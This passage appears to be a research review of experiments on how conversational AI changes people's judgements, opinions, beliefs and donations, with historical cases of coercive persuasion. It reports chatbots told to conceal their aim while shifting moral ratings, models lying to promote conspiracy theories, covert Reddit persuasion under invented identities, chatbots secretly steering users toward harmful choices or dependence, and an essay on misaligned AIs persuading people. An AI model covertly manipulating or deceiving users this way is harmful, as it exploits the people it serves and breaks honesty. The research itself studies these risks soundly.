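| Participants | 200 American adults | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up |
| Subject of the chat | Another person's dilemma | A questionable act, such as a manager promoting a relative |
| Length of the chat | Up to ten minutes | Five minutes for each act |
| Model's instructions | Help the person reason, without recommending anything | Move the person's rating in a set direction |
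| Comparison | Reading a fixed AI text about the same dilemma | Chatting about something neutral, such as cats and dogs |
| Outcome | Value priorities, measured with new items each time | Immorality of the same act, from 1 to 9 |
| Immediate effect | 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal focus | 1.25 points stricter, or 0.50 more lenient |
| Later effect | Close to zero after the next task | 1.48 points stricter, or 0.67 more lenient, after two weeks |

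In the American experiment, each person read three real dilemmas from an online forum, one at a time. One writer was wondering whether to take a better job in another city when his partner liked where they lived. Another was a young man whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and rated 19 portraits of people with different values. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read the fixed text.

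Rahman and colleagues scored each person by subtracting social focus from personal focus. If Ruth's ratings average 3.6 for the values in the personal half of the circle and 4.8 for those in the social half, her score is −1.2. A typical shift of 0.4 would raise it to −0.8, and she would still be much more concerned with security and other people than with her own advancement. The average participant started closer to the middle, between −0.3 and −0.5, so the same shift brought the averages of all three chatbot groups to about zero or just above.

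The effect was surprisingly large given that the models were instructed not to argue for any value. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, d was 0.51 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini, about as large as in many experiments that openly promoted a value. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on the individualism of the Western texts and people that had shaped them, but they did not test this. People who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read, and extra time thinking about someone whose own wishes were at stake could have had the same effect whatever the model's leanings.

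By the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the chatbot groups differed from the comparison group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group's own drift towards personal focus, so the chatbot groups had not fully returned to where they began. Working through the dilemmas may have shifted everyone a little, and the chat may mainly have made that shift happen earlier.

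In Hong Kong, the researchers chose eight acts that people tend to find moderately wrong, including a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a judge trying a friend's case. Participants rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot built on the Chinese model Doubao, and chatted about neutral topics after rating the other four. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot tried to lower the rating by asking about motives, pressure on the person or whether the harm could be repaired. If the rating was below 5, it tried to raise it by bringing up harm and duty. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The chatbot was told not to reveal its aim.

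On average, participants' ratings moved in the intended direction but stayed on the same side of the midpoint of 5. Ratings that had averaged 3.2 rose to 4.4 immediately after the chat and 4.7 two weeks later, while those that had averaged 7.5 fell to 7.0 and then 6.8. The published effect sizes, with d between 0.74 and 1.58 immediately after the chat, are not comparable with the much smaller ones in the American experiment, because Teng and colleagues analysed high and low ratings separately. Ratings from only one side of the midpoint vary less, which makes d larger.

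People's opinion of the chatbot did not reflect its influence in either experiment. In the American experiment, participants who liked the AI more did not shift more. In Hong Kong, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That is plausible, but a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it only moderately convincing.

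### Why one effect faded and the other did not

The Hong Kong experiment measured judgements of particular acts, while Rahman and colleagues measured priorities among broad values. A judgement about one manager can rest on a few considerations, such as the family pressure he was under, and anyone who remembers them two weeks later has the same grounds for leniency as before. Priorities among broad values don't rest on particular considerations in this way. Rahman and colleagues think that a conversation makes some values more prominent for a while, and that the next situation makes others more prominent. Their third dilemma was a new situation, whereas participants in Hong Kong returned to the acts they had discussed.

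Participants may also have remembered the rating they gave the manager straight after the chat and repeated it two weeks later to be consistent. This was hardly possible in the American experiment, because no portrait appeared twice.

Directed persuasion should also have a stronger effect than neutral discussion, because a chatbot that argues for one side gives people reasons they can remember and reuse. But the Hong Kong experiment cannot show how much arguing for one side mattered, because people in the comparison condition did not discuss the act at all. A chatbot that discussed the manager without taking sides might also have changed their ratings. When people think about almost any act for five minutes, they find some reason against their first judgement, which would make both harsh and mild judgements more moderate.

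This is a serious difficulty because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way on their own. Suppose a woman's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is a 5, but she gives a 4 on some days and a 6 on others. If she gives a 4 in the experiment, the chatbot will argue for a stricter view, but her next rating would probably have been higher anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is the same return to a settled level that Kiley and Vaisey found in American attitudes.

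Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the acts that participants had not discussed into those they had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Neither set's ratings changed significantly during the five minutes of neutral chat, while the ratings of discussed acts did. Regression therefore does not explain the immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, and the low ones rose slightly. The ratings of discussed acts stayed at their level after the chatbot conversation, which the researchers take as proof that persuasion lasted. But because the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, some of the leniency that participants showed after two weeks would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

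The researchers' overall measure does not correct for regression to the mean. For discussed acts, it counts any movement in the direction the chatbot argued for, usually towards the middle of the scale, as a success. For undiscussed acts, it adds up rises and falls, which cancel out. Regression therefore raises the figure for discussed acts but not the one for undiscussed acts. Even so, the difference between them at two weeks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The finding that judgements became stricter over the two weeks rests on 26 people, because the others who returned had rated none of the discussed acts below 5. Choosing the direction at random for every act would have removed most of these doubts, since regression would then have worked against the chatbot as often as for it.

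### Values or verdicts

The title of the Hong Kong paper describes the effect as "lasting changes in human moral values". "Lasting" is fair if it means two weeks, though the size of the remaining effect is uncertain. "Values" is harder to defend, because a value applies across situations and the participants rated only acts that they had already discussed. Someone who judges a manager's favouritism more leniently because the manager's family pressed him may still disapprove of favouritism in general as strongly as before.

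The punishment ratings also suggest a narrow effect. Arguments for leniency did not significantly reduce the punishment participants wanted, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot had instructions to change views of immorality, not punishment, and that these are separate judgements. They may be right, but a change in an underlying value should also have affected closely related judgements that the chatbot had not targeted.

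The experiment gives good evidence that a directed five-minute chat can change how people judge the case they discussed, and weaker evidence that some of the change lasts two weeks. Showing a change in moral values would require participants to judge new cases of favouritism more leniently, or to give fairness a lower priority on a general questionnaire, for months afterwards.

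## What AI conversations change: opinions, beliefs and donations

The chatbot in Hong Kong changed how people judged particular acts, but there was little sign that it changed their values. Most experiments on AI persuasion also concern particular judgements, such as whether a policy is good, whether a candidate deserves a vote or whether a conspiracy theory is true. These experiments are far larger than those on values, and some compare AI with skilled human persuaders. None was designed to change a disposition, so they measure how persuasive AI already is but not whether there are dispositions it cannot change.

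### A contest with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated a stance on British policy before and after discussing it by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers subtracted the change in a control group that had a neutral chat, to remove any shift caused by answering twice or spending time in a chat. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

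The human persuaders were random laypeople, talented amateurs, elite debaters and canvassers. The researchers found the talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the best tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid time for research and the chance of a £1,000 prize. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

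| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
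| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy stances. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was, and nobody exceeded the AI's average. The most persuasive person was a coached debater, whose estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below that average.

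The coaching was meant to help the debaters catch up with the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them could talk to it, read its instructions, and compare their old messages with what it would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. These figures count any move across the midpoint, even from 45 to 55, so they don't show how many people gave up a strong conviction. Some people near the midpoint would also have crossed it without any persuasion, though this is equally true of the human groups. The debaters had voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders used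 the same ones, so the experiments probably left out the questions on which people are hardest to move.

Strong initial disagreement did not protect people from the AI, but such disagreement is not necessarily deeply rooted, since a person can disagree strongly with a proposal they first considered a minute ago. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to a stance at the outset and 3.7 among those fairly favourable, who had less room to move. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge may give a little protection, but these figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not how far it moved people in total.

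### More claims, true or not

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. That version tied with the coached debaters and moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI did.

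The longer replies contained more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for this number, being an AI gave no clear further advantage. They do not know why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

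If this explanation is right, the result may not extend to speech. At a typical 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, almost as many as the AI's average message contained. Text chat slows people down, and the experimenters slowed them further by disabling copy and paste and by preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply. AI can speak too, but it would have less of an advantage over a human speaker than over a slow typist. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a doctor might do better. These experiments show AI beating some of the best human persuaders in one setting, but superhuman persuasion would require a clear lead in several important settings.

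Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Persuasiveness and accuracy also conflicted in an earlier, larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain to find out what makes a model persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each change.

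| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in openly available models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
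| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained the reward model, a second AI, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

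Giving the model information about the person added less than one point in every version, which is surprising because many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each individual. In some conversations the model had information about what the person thought about the issue and why, and some versions also used details such as age and party. Two psychological techniques made models less persuasive than the plain instruction did. One was appealing to people's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, a method in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories.

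The researchers checked 466,769 claims for accuracy and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that optimised a chatbot only for persuasion would probably spread more false claims, even if the campaign never asked for them.

Chatbots thus seem to change opinions mainly by giving people facts, or apparent facts, that they had not considered. That method suits policy questions, but it is hard to think of a fact that would change who someone is attracted to.

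### Candidates and conspiracy theories

People usually hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about the details of policy. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about ten points towards the chatbot's candidate.

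Tadepalli notes that these effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the chatbots again persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. Americans had probably already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump, which may be why their views changed less than those of Canadians and Poles.

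Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists thought that such beliefs met deep emotional needs and would therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had failed because the evidence was too weak and too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. For most people, the conversation weakened the belief without removing it. Someone who had rated a theory at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64, still leaning towards believing it.

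In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, attached a warning to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had found that the screening rules in their paper didn't match those in their analysis, and that faults in the public data made some of the published figures hard to reproduce. They told the journal that a new analysis supported their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand still put the reduction at about 20% in the data archive accompanying their correction.

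Later experiments make it unlikely that the whole effect came from those errors. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that varied several features of the conversations, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also weakened beliefs tied to a centuries-old prejudice. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on that study, so it is not an independent replication.

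The method can also make people believe false theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted a theory as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against it.

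Truth did have some advantages. Large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of a chatbot promoting one. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Conversations against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while conversations in favour had little effect.

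### Pennies for charity

A change of opinion may not lead to action. In an earlier study, members of Hackenburg's team had found that the information-dense conversations that best changed opinions were less effective at getting people to take political action. For its fourth experiment of 2025–26, the team therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a small donation to the charity Save the Children would achieve. Claude competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give.

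Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large as the canvassers'. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and donors gave more on average.

Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that the result may not apply to real decisions about giving, because nobody could donate more than a pound. The firm's real campaigns for Save the Children had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. It is also easier to give away part of an unexpected bonus than money already in one's bank account. Even so, the experiment shows that a chatbot can change what people do with real money.

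The effect on giving did not last. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

### Opinions months later

Changes in opinion lasted better than changes in generosity. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on opinions remained after a month. The drop in belief in conspiracy theories was still present after two months.

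In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 participants in the contest with human persuaders for their opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If the standard deviation of the answers is 30 points, the AI's remaining effect is a d of about 0.06.

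An effect that small could still matter in a close election. Its persistence after ten months also suggests that people had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since politeness would be unlikely to last that long. Some psychologists argue that opinions formed without much thought fade faster than others. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them with facts they had no time to examine, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect, but it kept at least as large a share of its initial size. Regular conversations might maintain the change or add to it, but these experiments did not test that.

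### Why campaigns achieve less

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments in which American political campaigns contacted a random subset of voters. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. It did persuade voters when it came long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but that effect faded. It also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put great effort into finding persuadable voters. The AI experiments resemble the first exception, because most of them measured opinions straight after the conversation.

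Conversations have been more effective at reducing prejudice. In a 2020 paper, Kalla and Broockman reported that canvassers who only presented arguments did not change attitudes towards immigrants without legal status. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters, a method called deep canvassing, reduced hostility for at least four months, though the effect was small (d = 0.08). In the British chatbot experiments, however, facts worked best and deep canvassing did badly. Stories may be less convincing from a chatbot, or facts may matter less to prejudice than to opinions about policy.

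Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has so far failed outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have also achieved little. In its first report on such operations, OpenAI described five that had used its models, and none had attracted much of a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

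The election result is weak evidence, because the Republicans could have lost for many other reasons and might have lost by more without the advertisements. The AI-generated advertisements were also fixed messages, which were much less persuasive than conversations in the British experiments.

The chatbots that a few campaigns used to text voters are a better test. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies. Even if the chatbot moves all 1,700 people by 13 points, about the AI's average in the contest with debaters, the average shift across all 100,000 is about 0.2 points. Campaigns may not have intended some of these chatbots to persuade anyone. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns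 using them to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have agreed to pay attention to long messages, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their opinions very strongly. A canvasser first has to keep the voter from closing the door. Simon agrees that getting people's attention is difficult, but thinks that changing their existing views is even harder. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which remains even if persuading them costs almost nothing.

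### Chatbots that people already use

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the company behind a popular chatbot already has their attention and could instruct its model to favour one side. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people in three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

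Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points, which shows that these people could be persuaded when they engaged with the arguments. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

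This is the best evidence so far that the gap between laboratory and field is real, but it does not cover every form of hidden influence. The chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy might have had a larger effect, though users might also have noticed and objected. An effect of one percentage point would still matter if the company had hundreds of millions of users and the election was close.

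People may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with a person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant discussed a trivial question, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that argued for the other side. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and changed their opinion more, than those who believed they were talking to a person. Many saw no point in arguing with an AI because they thought it could not change its mind.

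A warning can restore some of that resistance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment using 60 British policy stances on which AI had previously been highly persuasive. Telling people they were talking to an AI made little difference, but telling them it intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on every stance by at least two points.

### How strong present AI is

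Linch weighs the same evidence and places current AI's persuasive skill somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional persuader. This is lower than the experiments alone suggest, partly because Linch counts many skills that the experiments do not measure, such as building relationships and influencing whole populations. Linch also gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to contests in artificial settings.

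Experiments can also underestimate AI, because published studies lag behind the newest models and ethical rules limit what researchers may try. Linch's main example is a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Researchers from Zurich posted arguments written by GPT-4o from anonymous accounts, some of which claimed invented identities. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. By contrast, contractors hired by OpenAI to rate arguments the same model had written for this kind of debate placed the model at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit result shows that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory, but the people in this experiment had asked for someone to change their minds.

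*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* replies more fundamentally to the argument that people can refuse to listen. An advanced AI might be impossible to avoid, because it could try to persuade a person's friends, allies and voters, and could shape nearly everything that person reads. People also tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them whom they trust. Tadepalli considers only direct communication and sets aside one version of this possibility, an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

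According to the essay, it is also doubtful that rival AIs would reliably protect people by answering each other, since one might not be able to catch the other's lies. Corrections worked in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but the researchers made sure that people who had heard the false claims also saw the correction. In ordinary life, a correction has to get people's attention, just as the original claim did.

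## Isolation, pressure and deception

Participants in the AI experiments could stop at any time, and afterwards went back to their usual friends, news and routines. A persuader has more power over people who cannot leave, who hear from nobody else, or who do not know that anyone is trying to influence them. Much of the evidence on such influence involves force, which is not persuasion, so talk may have contributed little when someone changed. But when talk fails even with force behind it, that is stronger evidence of the limits of talk than a failed advertisement would be.

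### Prisoners of war in Korea

During the Korean War, some American prisoners made broadcasts praising the Chinese Communists or confessed to waging germ warfare. Many people at home concluded that the Chinese had an irresistible technique for remaking minds, which became known as brainwashing. *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein's paper for a 1961 yearbook, explained the prisoners' behaviour mainly by their need to survive and their isolation from one another.

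More than 40% of the prisoners died in the first six months from poor food, cold and untreated illness. Conditions later improved, but the Chinese broke up every group that might have helped a man resist. They separated officers from their men, removed the leaders who emerged in their place, banned religious services and used so many informers that prisoners stopped trusting each other. They held back most letters from home and suggested that the men's families had abandoned them. Everyone had to attend daily lectures and discussions. Cooperative prisoners got extra food, cigarettes and freedom of movement, while those who kept resisting did hard labour.

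Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated range from 10% to 70%, because investigators disagreed about what counted. Some acts were as minor as signing a peace petition, others as serious as confessing to germ warfare. Schein considers the figures nearly meaningless, since the men often could not tell what would help the enemy. Most prisoners cooperated only as far as they had to, like the students who misled their therapists to keep their financial aid. Schein judged that almost none converted to communism.

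The history website Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans captured and interned, 4,418 who returned and 21 who refused to go home. About one in 210 survivors therefore refused, and most of the 21 later left China. Refusal is also a poor measure of belief, because a man who had informed on other prisoners had reason to fear going home. The *Introduction for The Hijacked War* reports that UN forces released 14,220 Chinese and 7,574 North Koreans who had refused to return to communist rule. These larger numbers don't show that the UN was better at persuasion, because many of the Chinese had earlier served in the Nationalist army, which fought the Communists in China's civil war, and anti-communist prisoners beat men who wanted to go home.

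The attempt to convert the Americans was not very competent. One lecturer, for example, told them that very few Americans owned cars. Declassified Chinese documents also suggest that the army largely gave up on converting them after mid-1951 because it found them less sympathetic than it had expected.

Some of China's civilian prisons tried harder. The police had arrested several hundred Western missionaries, business people and professionals. In the Peking prison, the most effective of these, a Westerner might share a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and who pressed him day and night to confess. Schein describes two stages. In the first, "unfreezing", hunger, exhaustion and humiliation wore the prisoner down until he badly wanted a way out. In the second, "changing", he came to see his cellmates as sincere and tried to understand why they thought him guilty.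 He could do this by reinterpreting his real actions, without inventing a crime. For example, he might remember a harmless letter about a trip through farmland and decide that it had given economic information to the Americans.

Perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. Few of them still held communist views after their release. Schein thought real change required both a highly effective prison and a prisoner already disposed to change. Of the Americans who came out under communist influence, several later wondered how they could have believed what they had professed, several wavered, and several still believed in their guilt and lived by the ethical principles they had learned. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed 25 Western former prisoners in Hong Kong, also found much distress and confusion but very few lasting converts.

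### Unification Church workshops

In the 1970s, parents in Britain and America began to accuse new religious movements of brainwashing. Their main target was the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Its members, known as Moonies, believed Moon was the Messiah. They worked long hours handing out tracts and selling flowers, and were willing to marry strangers.

In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join the church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A 1984 review of Barker's book in The Spectator gives the share who were full-time members after two years as 4%. Around the same time, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United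 States, with results Barker calls remarkably similar.

The workshops relied on attention and flattery, and hosts never left a guest alone. Some recruiters also lied. Galanter wrote that about half of the new American members in the early 1970s had been recruited through deception, especially around San Francisco.

Barker argued that techniques that nine in ten people resist cannot be irresistible. Critics replied that 4% is a remarkable success rate, because only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass rallies, and those people then returned to their jobs and families. Both arguments are sound, but neither shows how many people joined because of the workshops. The guests had chosen to attend, and some may have been looking for a religion to join. Nobody followed a comparison group of similar people who stayed away.

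An average would be a misleading summary of these workshops' effects. Suppose commitment to the church is measured from 0 to 100, and of 1,000 guests, 40 end at 100 and the rest at 0. The average is 4 points, slightly less than untrained members of the public achieved in the British policy conversations, even though 40 people have given up their careers and reorganised their lives around a new belief.

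Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the movement. Barker reports that the victims often returned to it more fanatical than before, although most would probably have left on their own.

The most extreme case is the People's Temple, an American religious group led by Jim Jones. In November 1978 Jones and more than 900 followers died at Jonestown, their settlement in the jungle of Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, gives reasons to doubt that the deaths show people can be talked into anything. Adults squirted the poison down babies' throats, nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and several people died from gunshots while trying to escape. Nobody knows how many of the adults drank willingly. Those who did had lived in isolation under Jones's authority and had rehearsed the suicide several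 times. If even a few were willing, such a group can sometimes get people to act against their desire to stay alive, which is one of the strongest dispositions they have.

### Obedience against one's own values

A persuader may not need to change people's values if people can be pressured to act against them. In 1963 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment with 40 men who thought they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the man who seemed to receive them was an accomplice. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used a series of prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went up to 450 volts. Milgram had asked psychology students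 to predict the result, and they expected about 1% to go that far.

The men obeyed without becoming cruel, and many sweated, trembled and protested while they pressed the switches. Obedience also depended heavily on the situation. In later versions, only about a fifth continued to the last switch when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and a tenth did so after seeing two other apparent participants refuse.

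Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's whole procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the accomplice first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of Burger's participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten buttons, also equivalent to 150 volts. These results suggest that people still obey in the early stages, but they cannot show how many would go to the end.

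The 65% figure also has critics. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's recordings and papers, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people much harder than the published account implied. Many participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, and those who believed in them were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants continued because they believed they were serving science, not simply because they were obeying. In Burger's experiment, nobody continued after the final prompt, the one that sounds most like an order. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the experimenter succeeded partly by persuasion, appealing to one thing the men valued to get them to act against another.

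### Chatbots with hidden aims

Chatbots can't physically confine people, but they can hide their goals. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product with needless extras or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but had a list of psychological tactics to use.

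| Share of decisions in which people switched | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

In the paper's summary, the figures for harmful purchases are 35.8% with the helpful chatbot and 62.3% with the hidden aim, which makes the effect somewhat smaller. The effect is large either way, and the psychological tactics did not increase it. At least three quarters of the people in every group found their chatbot helpful. In the purchase scenarios, however, 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim, and 29% of those whose chatbot also used the tactics, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

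These choices cost participants nothing, and they had little information beyond what the chatbot told them. People spending their own money might check a second source. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues had screened out people with mental health problems, who may be easier to manipulate. The experiment cannot show how long the effect would have lasted, because the researchers told everyone the best answers at the end. The chatbots also only needed to change what people believed about the options, not what they valued.

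*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested beliefs instead of choices. In the study, 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user dependent on it, while others had a benign incentive or none. The harmful incentives doubled the odds that someone's belief would move in the harmful direction. If 30% of people's beliefs would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%.

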